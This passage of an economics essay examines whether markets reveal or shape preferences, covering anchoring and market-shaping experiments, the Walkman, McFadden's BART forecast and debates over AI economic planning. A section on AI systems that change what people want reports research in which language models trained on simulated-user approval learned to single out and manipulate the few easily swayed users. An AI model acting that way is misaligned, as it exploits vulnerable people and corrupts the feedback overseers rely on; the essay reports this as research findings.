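The argument therefore depends on free will, as Buchanan acknowledged. Russo (2023), in *The God of the Market*, compares him with Martin Luther, who also thought free choice and perfect foreknowledge were incompatible. Luther kept foreknowledge and gave up free will, while Buchanan, an atheist, did the reverse. Russo answers both with the theory of Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit. Molina held that God knows what could happen, what each person would freely do in any circumstances, and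 what will happen. If it is true that Quentin would freely choose the fish in this restaurant tonight, a being who knew everything would know that, and the knowledge would not force him to choose it. Philosophers and theologians dispute whether such truths exist, but if they do, Buchanan's argument fails.

Russo then makes the weaker argument that the state cannot know what people would freely choose because it is not God. This is more plausible, but it is no longer a proof. It has the same problem as Rothbard's objection to assuming constant tastes, which is that a forecast can be useful without being certain.

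Buchanan's conclusion might also be true by definition. He wrote that the order of the market is "defined as the outcome of the process that generates it". By that definition, a system that gave all its users exactly what they would have bought would not produce the market's order, just as a perfect copy of a painting is not by the original painter. But then the conclusion does not imply that anyone would be worse off under such a system.

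### A dilemma for the critics

Suppose traders happen to bring coffee to one town and tea to another, and after some years people in each town prefer the drink they are used to. Each market now supplies what its customers like best, but it would also have done so if the traders had gone to the opposite towns. If we judge a market only by how well it supplies what people prefer, a ministry that gave everyone nothing but tea until they learned to like it would do equally well.

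If trade forms preferences, satisfying them is weak evidence that markets serve people well. The evidence is stronger if trade discovers preferences, but then the preferences already existed and another method might find them. Critics of AI planning tend to use both ideas. Boettke and Giguère praise markets for discovery, while the Cosmos Institute's essay argues that trading partly creates preferences. Each may be right about different wants, such as a diabetic's need for insulin and a teenager's taste in trainers, but markets can't have discovered a want to the extent that trade created it.

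Buchanan's answer was that economists should stop judging markets by their results, give up the idea of an efficiency that exists apart from trade, and value markets because the process is voluntary. This position is consistent, but it changes the objection to AI from the claim that a computer would misjudge what people want to the claim that people would not have agreed to the outcome. The second objection hardly applies to a shopper who asks an AI agent to choose for her and can send the goods back.

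According to Irwin and Yuengert, Hayek did not rely on efficiency either. He argued that markets give people more scope to pursue their own aims, and that abandoning them would cause widespread suffering. The second argument is about results, but it avoids the dilemma because hunger is bad whatever people have learned to like. However, it supports having markets in general, not the claim that they find each person's true preferences. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, adds that competition through innovation is not certain to serve the common good, because nobody can foresee its consequences.

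People can also judge a preference by how they came to have it. Someone who learned to love the piano through years of lessons may be glad of it, while someone who took up smoking because of an advertisement may not. By this standard, a preference isn't automatically good because someone ends up with it, and a market or a planner could fail to meet the standard.

### Arbitrary prices and orderly choices

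How much the dilemma matters depends on how many preferences form during trade. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay for it. A random draw, like the one in Ivan's lamp lottery, could make either answer binding.

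| Average amount students would pay | Lowest fifth of social security numbers | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The amounts in each column are sensible relative to each other. Students with the highest social security numbers and those with the lowest would both pay more for the rare wine than for the average one, and more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. But students with the highest numbers would pay more for the trackball than those with the lowest numbers would pay for the keyboard. In an auction among these students, many of the goods would have gone to those with high numbers.

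The students might have taken the number as a hint about what the goods were worth, so Ariely and colleagues also used something with no shop price. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream over headphones. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, answering three times for each length. People who had started from 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and people who had started from 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the difference between the groups did not shrink over the nine rounds.

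An auction did not remove the difference either. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid to earn money by listening. The three lowest bidders heard the sound, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Payments averaged 8 cents a sound in groups that had started from 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that had started from a dollar. Bids converged within each group but not between the two kinds of group. The participants were learning from the bids of others in their group, who had all started from the same arbitrary price.

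Some of their preferences were more stable. In a version with larger payments, people with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and people with low ones demanded $3.55. Yet these numbers had no effect on where people ranked the noise in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. They seemed to know how unpleasant the noise was compared with other nuisances, but not how much money would make up for it.

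These experiments also make consistent purchases harder to interpret. A student who remembers agreeing to pay $25 for an average wine will agree to pay at least that much for a better one. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered every choice and acted consistently with it would never make circular choices, even if the first choice had been arbitrary. So the supermarket shoppers whose records nearly satisfied GARP may have had settled tastes before they started shopping, or may have stuck to earlier decisions. Either would help a learner forecast their next purchase, but only settled tastes would show that the market had revealed preferences that already existed.

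*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), by the same researchers, discusses Mark Twain's story of a boy who has to whitewash a fence. Tom presents the chore as a rare opportunity, and his friends end up paying to do it and enjoying it. The story suggests that people may sometimes be unsure even whether they should pay for an experience or be paid for it.

Later experiments found much weaker effects of arbitrary numbers. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that such numbers had very little influence on valuations of ordinary goods and none on valuations of lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect than the original. The threefold differences in the table are therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of a random number.

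### Whether markets correct valuations or shape them

People who start out unsure may learn what they want through reflection and practice, such as repeated trading. The economist Charles Plott proposed this *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). If it is right, odd behaviour in a first experiment is mostly error, and experience should reduce it.

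Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), compare Plott's hypothesis with a *shaping hypothesis*, under which people with vague preferences may treat the market price as a cue and adjust their valuations towards it, even when it contains no information about what the good is worth to them. In repeated auctions for lotteries, the gap between what people would pay for a lottery and what they would accept to give one up shrank, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. But valuations also moved towards earlier prices, as the shaping hypothesis predicts.

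Shaping alone can close that gap. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the price is above most bids. If people adjust their bids towards the price, bids rise. In the matching auction for sellers, the price is below most asking prices, so the same adjustment lowers them. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) tested this with coffee mugs and groups of ten. Bids rose and asking prices fell in second-price auctions. The reverse happened in ninth-price auctions, where the price is below most bids and above most asking prices. A mug is equally useful under either rule, so people were not simply discovering what it was worth to them.

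Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple formula for shaping:

new bid = old bid + *θ* × (last price − old bid)

If *θ* is 0, prices have no influence. If it is 0.25, someone who asked for £2 when the price was £4 will ask for £2.50 next time.

Tufano tested the hypothesis on 200 students. After tasting the drink, they said how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade. He assigned them at random to markets of five or seven people, in which the middle asking price became the market price, and ran six rounds. If everyone were discovering a settled preference, average asking prices should have stayed similar across markets. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asking prices, which is consistent with chance. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%. Tufano had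 also tried to influence people with arbitrary starting prices, but these had no significant effect, so they do not explain why the markets diverged.

Markets penalise only those valuation errors that lead to a bad trade or a missed one, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) explain in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Suppose Rosa has a lottery ticket that is worth £4 to her, and she asks for £6. If the market price is £5, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. But if the price is £8, she sells anyway and never learns that her asking price was too high. This kind of discipline can make the market price accurate while leaving many individual valuations wrong.

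Market experience does not correct every inconsistency. In one experiment, repetition narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices but did not make *preference reversals* less common. In a typical reversal, someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but puts a higher price on the large one.

In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (2016), Isoni, Brooks and colleagues devised a way to separate shaping from correction. Their 204 students traded a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Before trading, everyone predicted the price in another group by choosing from a list of ranges. One list started at "£20 or more" and went down, and the other started at £1–£2 and went up. The lists contained no information about the lottery, but they influenced the prices people asked for it.

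| | High list | Low list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, round 1 | £10.19 | £6.90 | £3.29 |
| Average price, round 8 | £6.33 | £4.38 | £1.95 |

Eight rounds of trading removed about two-fifths of the difference between the two groups' prices. When Isoni and colleagues fitted a curve to project the trend, the prices still seemed to be approaching different values.

In a second test, Isoni and colleagues mixed owners of a poor lottery, worth £3.40 on average, with owners of a good one, worth £12.60, without telling them. The design kept the price between £7 and £9. Most owners of the poor lottery could sell at a very favourable price, and most owners of the good one had no reason to sell, so mistakes rarely left anyone worse off. Valuations still moved towards the price. They then regrouped people so that everyone in a market had the same lottery, which allowed the market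 to correct errors again. Across the two tests, correction sometimes weakened the effects of shaping but did not eliminate them. The researchers nonetheless consider it "too extreme" to say that preferences are completely malleable. Their results are consistent with people having underlying preferences that irrelevant prices can shift.

Not every experiment has found shaping. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) studied preference reversals in repeated auctions. Tufano reports that they found no significant movement towards earlier prices.

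The experiments give the formation claim some support, because they show that prices can change how people value things. But they give little support for preferring market valuations to surveys on the grounds that trading brings out what people really want. The prices that changed people's valuations in these experiments contained no information about how much they would like the goods.

### Experienced traders

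Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each person the other item in exchange. About nine in ten kept what they had, although random assignment should have left roughly half of them with the item they liked less. Economists call this reluctance to part with one's possessions the *endowment effect*. The strongest evidence that trading improves choices comes from markets for sports memorabilia. List reported in 2003 that inexperienced collectors showed the same reluctance but experienced traders did not.

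That comparison could not show whether trading had changed people or whether people without the bias were more likely to become traders. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, therefore assigned trading experience at random. He recruited 60 people at a sportscard show near Chicago who normally made no trades. He gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia at the first two shows, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. At each of three shows, he also gave every participant an item and offered to swap it for another.

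| Share who swapped | No added experience | Added experience |
|---|---|---|
| September | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| December | 10.7% | 34.5% |
| February | 20.7% | 55.2% |

By February, the people with added experience were swapping about as often as would be expected if the endowment effect had disappeared. List mentions other possible explanations, including chance in a small sample. Participants he had rewarded for trading might also have felt he wanted them to trade.

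The result does not show that trading gave these people new tastes. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspect that the second matters more. A collector may know which of two cards he likes but worry about being cheated. Experience would then remove his fear of trading and let him choose according to a ranking he already had. That would support Plott against the formation claim. It would also support the revelation claim in a limited way, since the collector's choices would show his preference only after he had practised trading.

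### Preferences formed without prices

Other people's choices can influence what someone chooses even when nothing is for sale. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited more than 14,000 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Visitors could listen to the songs, rate them and download them for free. Some saw only the song titles and band names. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

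The eight worlds began identically, and the researchers assigned people to them at random, yet one song finished first in one world and fortieth in another. If visitors had only been discovering fixed tastes, the charts should have been much the same. Popularity was more unequal and harder to predict where people could see the download counts, and both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered. The songs that did best among visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly when counts were shown, and the worst rarely did well.

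Downloads alone cannot show that people's tastes changed. Visitors probably listened first to the songs that others had downloaded, so people in two worlds could have had the same tastes but heard different music. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed new visitors a chart with the order of popularity reversed. Many songs kept their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered. Experience similarly reduced, but did not remove, the influence of an irrelevant cue on Isoni and colleagues' lottery prices.

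The experiment weakens the link between markets and how preferences form. Visitors paid nothing, so whatever effect the download counts had on what they wanted did not come from trade. Trade is therefore at most one of several processes that form preferences. The experiment also shows a limit of stored data, because a complete record of downloads in one world would have been an unreliable guide to which songs succeeded in another.

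### Predicting a preference before it forms

If preferences form in regular ways, a learner can model the process. In Tufano's simple formula, if the price stays at £4 and *θ* is 0.25, someone who first asks for £2 will then ask for £2.50, about £2.88 and about £3.16. A learner who knew the first bid, the price and *θ* could forecast the later valuations before the person had them. Similarly, knowing the business students' social security numbers would have helped someone guess what they would pay for a keyboard, even though the students had probably never considered the question. Experiments in which known cues influence how people form preferences are therefore evidence against Buchanan's claim that nobody could predict the result.

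The psychologist Paul Schrater and co-authors built a fuller model in 2014, in which a person infers how much they like an item compared with different amounts of money. It reproduces ordinary supply and demand curves and some anomalous ones, and predicts choices among many risky lotteries. In such a model, people work out their preferences from experience, and a computer can follow the same steps.

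To use a model of this kind, the learner needs to know which cues people have encountered. A receipt shows that someone paid $30 for a keyboard, but not that she had just looked at one for $90. The learner may also need experiments to estimate *θ*, because people can move towards a price either when they are correcting a mistake or when the price is swaying them.

Some outcomes would remain unpredictable even with a good model. In Music Lab, a few early downloads could attract more, so small accidents grew into large differences. A forecaster could have predicted that each world would have big hits, but not reliably which songs they would be. Buchanan's conclusion may hold in cases like this, though for a reason unrelated to free will. A system that tracked early downloads could revise its forecast, which supports using live data but doesn't show that prices are needed.

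### When an AI system changes what people want

An AI system that recommends songs or answers questions also provides cues, possibly every day. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what such a system should aim for if it changes the wants it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose a music service can play Tess either pop or jazz for a year, and she would gradually learn to like jazz if it played that.

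| | Score by her present tastes | Score by her tastes after a year of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pop** | 6 | 6 |
| **Jazz** | 2 | 9 |

If the service goes by her present tastes, it plays pop and never introduces her to anything she would have to learn to like. If it goes by her later tastes, it plays jazz. Jazz seems the better choice here, but few people would want a service to move them from news to conspiracy videos, even though the scores could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims for an AI system and found that each either risks giving it a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious.

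Markets have the same problem, as with the towns that learned to like coffee and tea, and advertisers have always tried to change what people want. But a chatbot can adapt to each person. In a later study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. The manipulation would hardly affect average satisfaction, and the manipulated users' feedback would make the system look better.

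Stored data have an advantage over live feedback here, because records made before a recommendation system was introduced show what people wanted without it. Once the system is in use, each new answer may come from someone it has already influenced. But the older records go out of date, and earlier advertisements and prices will have shaped them too. For a current comparison, a company could withhold recommendations from a randomly chosen group and later check how their tastes differed from everyone else's. The difference would show how far the system had changed people's wants. To learn whether people welcomed the change, the company could tell them about it and ask.

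## Predicting demand for products that do not yet exist

No record of past choices includes a product that nobody has offered yet. Boettke and Giguère rely on this when they argue that much of what will matter tomorrow "has not yet been imagined today". But launching a new product requires someone to imagine it, predict how many people will want it at a given price, and confirm the prediction by letting people choose it. People who manage one of these tasks may fail at another, as several companies did with the Walkman.

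### The Walkman

In an essay, the Cosmos Institute attributes the Walkman's success to judgement rather than data. In its account, Akio Morita noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars, and sensed a demand that Sony's surveys had missed. The institute argues that he succeeded by changing the idea of what a music player could be, and that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted could have replaced this.

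Sony may never have run such surveys. Sony Insider's *Sony's Walkman Turns 30 Years Old* (2009), a detailed history on a fan site, describes doubts among staff and retailers but mentions no consumer surveys. The hobby site Pocket Calculator Show quotes Morita telling Playboy in 1982 that "the market research is all in my head". In a third version, from Acosta Maya's *The Sony Walkman* (2000), Sony's marketing department judged the product a failure from what it already knew about customers' needs for tape recorders.

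If that version is right, the department had looked at the wrong evidence. Customers asked whether a tape recorder needs to record would almost certainly say yes. Acosta Maya argues that Sony could have asked when and where people wanted to listen to music, and that it already had data on a trend towards "music on the move". Customers also rarely recorded anything outside the home. This is easier to see in hindsight, but it undermines the claim that no data could have pointed to the Walkman.

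Accounts also differ on who thought of the Walkman. According to Sony Insider, Sony co-founder Masaru Ibuka asked for a lighter stereo for long flights. Kristensen (2014), in *Sony Walkman, Japan*, traces the idea to a reorganisation in October 1978, when the tape recorder division lost much of its business but still had to make the same profit. In both accounts, engineers adapted the Pressman, a small recorder that Sony already sold, by removing the recording function and adding stereo playback.

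The German-born inventor Andreas Pavel, working outside Sony, had imagined a similar product even earlier. According to Adweek (2015), he took his "Stereobelt", a portable cassette player with headphones, to Yamaha, Grundig, ITT and other manufacturers in 1977. They all turned him down, doubting that anyone would want to wear headphones in public. Pavel had already imagined the product for them, and they stood to make money by predicting demand correctly, but they still got it wrong.

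Morita expected the Walkman to sell so well that he ordered 30,000, although Sony's best-selling tape recorder sold only about 15,000 a month. Sony had sold just 3,000 Walkmans by the end of July 1979, the first month. Staff then took the machine onto busy trains, and new recruits let passers-by in Tokyo's shopping districts listen to it. All 30,000 had sold by the end of August.

The first month of Walkman sales was misleading about demand. Most people had never heard music through such a machine, so their failure to buy it showed little about whether they would like it. Sony Insider reports that young people's sceptical expressions turned to delight when they put on the headphones. Sony could observe this reaction without selling anything, whether listening revealed a taste or helped to form one. But it could learn how many of those listeners would pay the full price of 33,000 yen only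 by offering them the Walkman at that price.

### Noticing what to do with what you know

The Cosmos Institute uses a story from the economist Israel Kirzner to explain what Morita did. A mother has tried everything to calm her teething child when a travelling salesman offers her a colourful toy for five dollars. The child loves it. The mother then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar.

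She knew about the marbles and the containers, which Kirzner calls *information-knowledge*, but she lacked *action-knowledge*, the alertness to act on those facts. The Institute concludes that a system holding every consumer's preferences and every method of production would still have only information-knowledge. An entrepreneur acts on an opportunity that nobody has recognised, and the Institute argues that no system can infer such an opportunity from known data.

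A computer could help more in this example than this conclusion suggests. Before the salesman knocked, the mother already wanted a calm child and owned the materials. The necessary data and the preference both existed, but she hadn't considered the right combination of objects. A house with 200 objects contains 19,900 pairs, which is far too many for a tired parent to go through but easy for a computer to list. The hard part is predicting demand, which here means judging which pair would please a teething child.

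A search can also find something nobody has recognised, as when a chess program plays a move no human player considered. But the rules of chess define winning, whereas someone looking for a new product has to decide which problem is worth solving. Ibuka knew what he wanted because he carried a heavy tape recorder onto aeroplanes himself. An AI system would have to learn about such annoyances from complaints, questions or observation. The profit of up to about four dollars on each toy also gave the salesman a reason to look, which a planning office might not have.

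### Valuing a combination nobody has sold

Demand for a new product is easier to predict if the product combines familiar features. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want goods only for their characteristics, such as a car's speed or a food's taste. A learner who knows how much people value each characteristic can then estimate how much they would value a new combination.

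Daniel McFadden developed a practical way to forecast choices between such options, as he recounts in the transport magazine Access (2002). His *multinomial logit model* extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to any number. Each option *i* gets a score *V*ᵢ, which adds up the values of its attributes, and its predicted share of choices is

exp(*V*ᵢ) / (exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*ₙ)).

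Suppose shops in 1978 sell four tape machines at the same price, and nobody has yet sold a pocket-sized stereo player that cannot record. Each machine's score is the natural log of its sales relative to those of a bulky mono recorder, which therefore scores 0. A pocket-sized mono recorder sells twice as well, so small size adds ln 2, or 0.69. A bulky stereo recorder sells four times as well as the bulky mono one, so stereo adds 1.39. A bulky stereo machine that cannot record sells half as well as one that can, so removing recording subtracts 0.69. The new machine's score is 0.69 + 1.39 − 0.69 = 1.39, and exp(1.39) is about 4, so its predicted sales are four times those of the bulky mono recorder.

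| Machine | exp(score) | Share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky mono recorder | 1 | 11% | 8% |
| Pocket mono recorder | 2 | 22% | 15% |
| Bulky stereo recorder | 4 | 44% | 31% |
| Bulky stereo player, no recording | 2 | 22% | 15% |
| **Pocket stereo player, no recording** | 4 | – | 31% |

The model predicts that the new machine will win 4/13 of sales, although the records contain no purchase of anything like it. The prediction requires only that existing products vary enough to separate the effects of size, sound and recording. If every stereo machine on sale had been able to record, the data could not show how much buyers of stereo machines cared about recording.

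The forecast also depends on a product's value being the sum of the values of its attributes. Small size may be worth much more in a machine with good sound, because people want to walk around listening to music but not to dictated letters. The model would then predict too few sales. Its predictions also cover only people who were going to buy a tape machine anyway, unless the researcher adds "buy nothing" as an option and has data on people who chose it.

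Another weakness is that the formula assumes a new product takes the same fraction of sales from every rival, so the ratio of sales between any two existing products stays the same. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose that, instead of the pocket player, a company launches an exact copy of the bulky stereo recorder in another colour. The copy also scores 1.39, so the model predicts the two stereo recorders together will have 62% of sales, up from 44%. In reality, the copy would mostly take sales from the original.

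Demand is even harder to predict when a product has an attribute that no earlier product had, because the value people place on that attribute can't be estimated from past choices. The manufacturers who rejected Pavel's invention were worried about such an attribute, wearing headphones in the street. They could not have learned from tape-recorder sales whether people would mind doing so.

### The forecast for San Francisco's new railway

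McFadden found a severe test for his model in the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed local people about their journeys in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once the trains were running. Their choices between cars and buses showed how they weighed time, cost and walking. The team could then describe BART by the same attributes and predict its share of journeys.

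The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. McFadden recalls in Access that it was loosely based on an older method, which estimated travel between zones from their size and the travel time between them, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". He forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

McFadden says that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) shows how much difference such errors could make. It tests another model from the same period, which used the choices 771 workers made before BART opened to predict what a later sample would do.

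| Journey to work | McFadden, predicted | McFadden, actual | Train, predicted | Train, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Train's model predicted nearly double BART's actual share, not much better than the official forecast. McFadden's famous forecast for BART closely matched its actual share, but his forecasts for other ways of travelling included larger errors. He overestimated the bus share by 2.7 percentage points, which is more than two-fifths of BART's actual share.

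Most of the error in Train's forecast came from overestimating how many workers would walk to BART. The model predicted that 7.5% would, but only 0.6% did, which was four people in the sample. More workers drove to the station than predicted, 5.2% instead of 3.9%.

Train investigated three possible causes. He first tried two models in which people choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport before picking a particular kind of public transport. These models relax the assumption that caused trouble with the copied stereo recorder. The original model had overestimated the total share of public transport by 37%, and the two new models still overestimated it by 35% and 22%, so the assumption explained at most part of the error.

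He then checked the data and found a simple mistake. The researchers had estimated 1975 walking times by adapting a computer simulation of the bus network planned for 1980. They removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining ones, which made the bus look more convenient than it was.

The third cause matters most for new products. In the model, walking to BART had the same unmeasured features as walking to a bus. After BART opened, people were significantly less likely to walk to it than the measured times and costs implied. Train tested whether they disliked the walk itself more than the walk to a bus, since car parks surround many stations, but found no significant difference. Something else about this way of travelling put people off, and the earlier choices contained no information about it. When he left walking to BART out of the comparison,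 the other predictions were much more accurate.

The model could therefore predict how people would respond to a new combination of known attributes, but not to an attribute they had never encountered. McFadden thinks researchers have since learned to predict some of these responses by asking people more about what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. Such answers may have the same biases as other surveys, but they are the only evidence about an unfamiliar feature until someone can try it.

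One accurate forecast is also limited evidence that McFadden's method is reliable. BART's planners had expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400. Access reports that few later forecasts for railways in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, even though McFadden's method was available. A better method doesn't help much if the people commissioning the forecast prefer a high number.

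### How often companies get it wrong

Private companies also often overestimate demand, even though they lose their own money when they do. Gmeiner and Harper cite research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* showing that around 40% of new consumer products fail. They add that 79% of American businesses founded in 2012 survived their first year, but only about half lasted five years. Businesses close for many reasons besides weak demand, so the product figure is more relevant here.

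Companies presumably expected most of these products to succeed, and about 60% did. A program that predicted success every time would be right that often, which gives a rough standard for judging any forecaster. To be useful, an AI system would have to beat that rate and identify the failures before companies spent money on them.

The failure rate also counts only products that companies launched, so it misses the mistake of rejecting a product that would have sold. Rejected products have no sales figures. If Sony had rejected the Walkman, as other manufacturers rejected the Stereobelt, the error would not appear in any statistic. A model trained on past launches learns little about ideas that companies never tried, which may include the most unusual ones.

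Famous successes make entrepreneurs' judgement look more reliable than it is. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Sony developed the Walkman and the camcorder without thorough consumer research, and that employees later believed they could repeat such successes but did not. People tell the story of Sony co-founder Akio Morita's confidence because he was right. Finding out whether an entrepreneur's judgement beats a statistical model would require also counting the confident entrepreneurs who were wrong.

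### What AI has shown so far

Some recent experiments come close to forecasting demand for new products. Maier and colleagues simulated ratings of ideas for personal-care products, Gui and Toubia tested their model on product types left out of its training, and Han and colleagues predicted reactions to new versions of Meta's chatbot. Only the chatbot forecasts were checked against what people did rather than what they said they would do.

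These forecasts were all about fairly familiar products. A new chatbot version resembles the old one, and most shampoos resemble other shampoos, so past reactions to similar features carry over. None of the experiments tested anything as strange as wearing headphones in the street was in 1979. A harder test would be to describe new products to a model whose training data ended before their launch, record its forecasts, and compare them with later sales. The test should include products that companies doubted, since a list of confident launches would miss cases like the Walkman.

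Also, people invented the products in these experiments. To test alertness, a retailer could give an AI system and a human design team the same budget, sell both sets of products, and compare the profits. The retailer would have to count every failed idea on both sides, because a system that proposes 10,000 products will probably propose at least one good one.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, doubts that AI can be entrepreneurial. He draws on Kiesling's argument that some knowledge exists only in the context of a particular action or interaction, and that no mechanism working in advance and outside the market can reproduce it. Davidson writes that "AI is an ex-ante, non-market mechanism". That description fits a model that forecasts sales from a fixed dataset, but not an AI system that orders 500 units of a new lamp, puts them in a shop and changes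 the design after seeing who buys them. Such a system would take part in a market, which answers Davidson's objection but does not support planning without a market.

### Which tasks need a market

People can imagine new products without a market. Pavel had his idea before anyone sold such a device, and a public authority planned BART. Markets may still give more people a reason to think of something new. If Kristensen's account is right, the Walkman began with a manager who had lost most of his products but still had to meet a profit target. Gmeiner and Harper note that China kept much of its state planning but let firms produce for the market once they had met the state's goals, which preserved some entrepreneurship even with weak property rights. This suggests that people can have an incentive to invent without a fully private economy, though that incentive does involve selling.

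Predicting demand requires evidence about similar choices, and market data are often the best available. But McFadden's team forecast demand for a public railway from people's actual choices between driving and taking public buses. They needed variety in the options people had already faced. When a new product has an unfamiliar feature, a prototype that people can try may be more informative than more sales records.

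To confirm a prediction, someone has to make the product available and see what people do. A railway can count its passengers, and a library can lend out a new device and see who borrows it again, without competing with anyone. But to find out how many people will pay 33,000 yen for a music player, someone has to offer it at that price or run a binding lottery like Ivan's. Even then, a sale is good evidence only once people know what they are being offered, as Sony's first month shows.

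Young buyers at Marui, a Japanese department store, predicted the Walkman's success and ordered 10,000 while major electrical retailers showed little interest. Experts disagreed about the product, and most of them were wrong. But companies could decide separately, so those that rejected Pavel's idea did not stop Sony, and other retailers' doubts did not stop Marui. This is a stronger argument for markets than the claim that nobody could have predicted the Walkman's success. A single planner with one forecasting model might have rejected the idea for everyone. A public agency could reduce this risk by funding several teams with different forecasts, as long as it let some of them go ahead with products that its own model predicted would fail.

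## What happens to the evidence when a central system or an AI agent replaces human trade

A public agency's forecasting teams are of little use without data, and much of the best data about what people want comes from sales. Pirrong argues from this that an AI planner would depend on the trade it replaces. Replying to Sandbu on Streetwise Professor, he considers an AI system that learns what people want, and what things cost to make, from huge numbers of recorded prices. If AI then decides who gets what, he writes, "those transactions will never occur, and AI can never get that information".

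A system that replaces trade could learn a great deal from existing market records, but those records would become outdated. It would start with every receipt that shops had stored and receive no new ones, while people continued to have children, change jobs and develop new tastes. If, for example, a tenth of the still-accurate records went out of date each year, 59% would describe people's tastes correctly after five years and 35% after ten.

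The planner's delivery records would not replace the evidence that trade provided about preferences. If the planner sends Dana three packets of coffee a month, the records show that she received three packets, even if she gives two away. A system trained on these records would learn to predict the planner's decisions rather than Dana's preferences.

Pirrong makes the same point about investment. A trading algorithm can infer some of what investors know from share prices, but only because investors have traded on that knowledge. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, argues that data from an economy without markets would lack "the counterfactual valuations that only competitive bidding reveals". A delivery record, for instance, does not show what anyone else would have given up for the same goods. By Nisan and Segal's theorem, an official could also get this information by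 asking the right questions, so "only" is too strong. But the official would have to keep asking as wants changed.

People also behave differently once they know that a system will act on what they do. Suppose a ministry decides to allocate heating oil each year according to how much each household burned the previous winter. The first year's figures are a reasonable guide to demand, because people who were paying for oil had no reason to waste it. But a family that turns the heating down this winter will get less oil next year, so it leaves the heating on. Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the behaviour it predicts. This also happens in markets. If a shop emails discount codes to people who abandon their online baskets, some customers will learn to do it to get the code.

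### Planned factories and open shops

Planners could avoid much of this problem by letting people keep choosing what to buy in shops, as Lange proposed. His plan also let people choose their jobs. He called this market socialism, but an encyclopedia entry on the website of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, classes it as a form of central planning. If that is right, a centrally planned economy can still produce a steady supply of shopping data.

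Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who have argued since the early 1990s that computers make detailed planning feasible, also keep consumer choice. In their scheme, people earn tokens for the hours they work and spend them in public shops, which cancel the tokens so that nobody can build up capital with them. Suppose a pair of boots and a coat each take ten hours of labour to make. If the boots sell out at ten tokens while the coats pile up, the shops raise the price of boots to 14 and cut the price of coats to eight. The planners then order more boots and fewer coats.

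A shopper choosing between boots and coats makes a live choice and gives something up, as Tupy and Boettke demand, even though no private company sells either product. For consumer goods, the dependence claim therefore applies only to plans that replace shopping with prediction. Sandbu's suggestion that AI might go beyond price information altogether sounds more like one of those plans.

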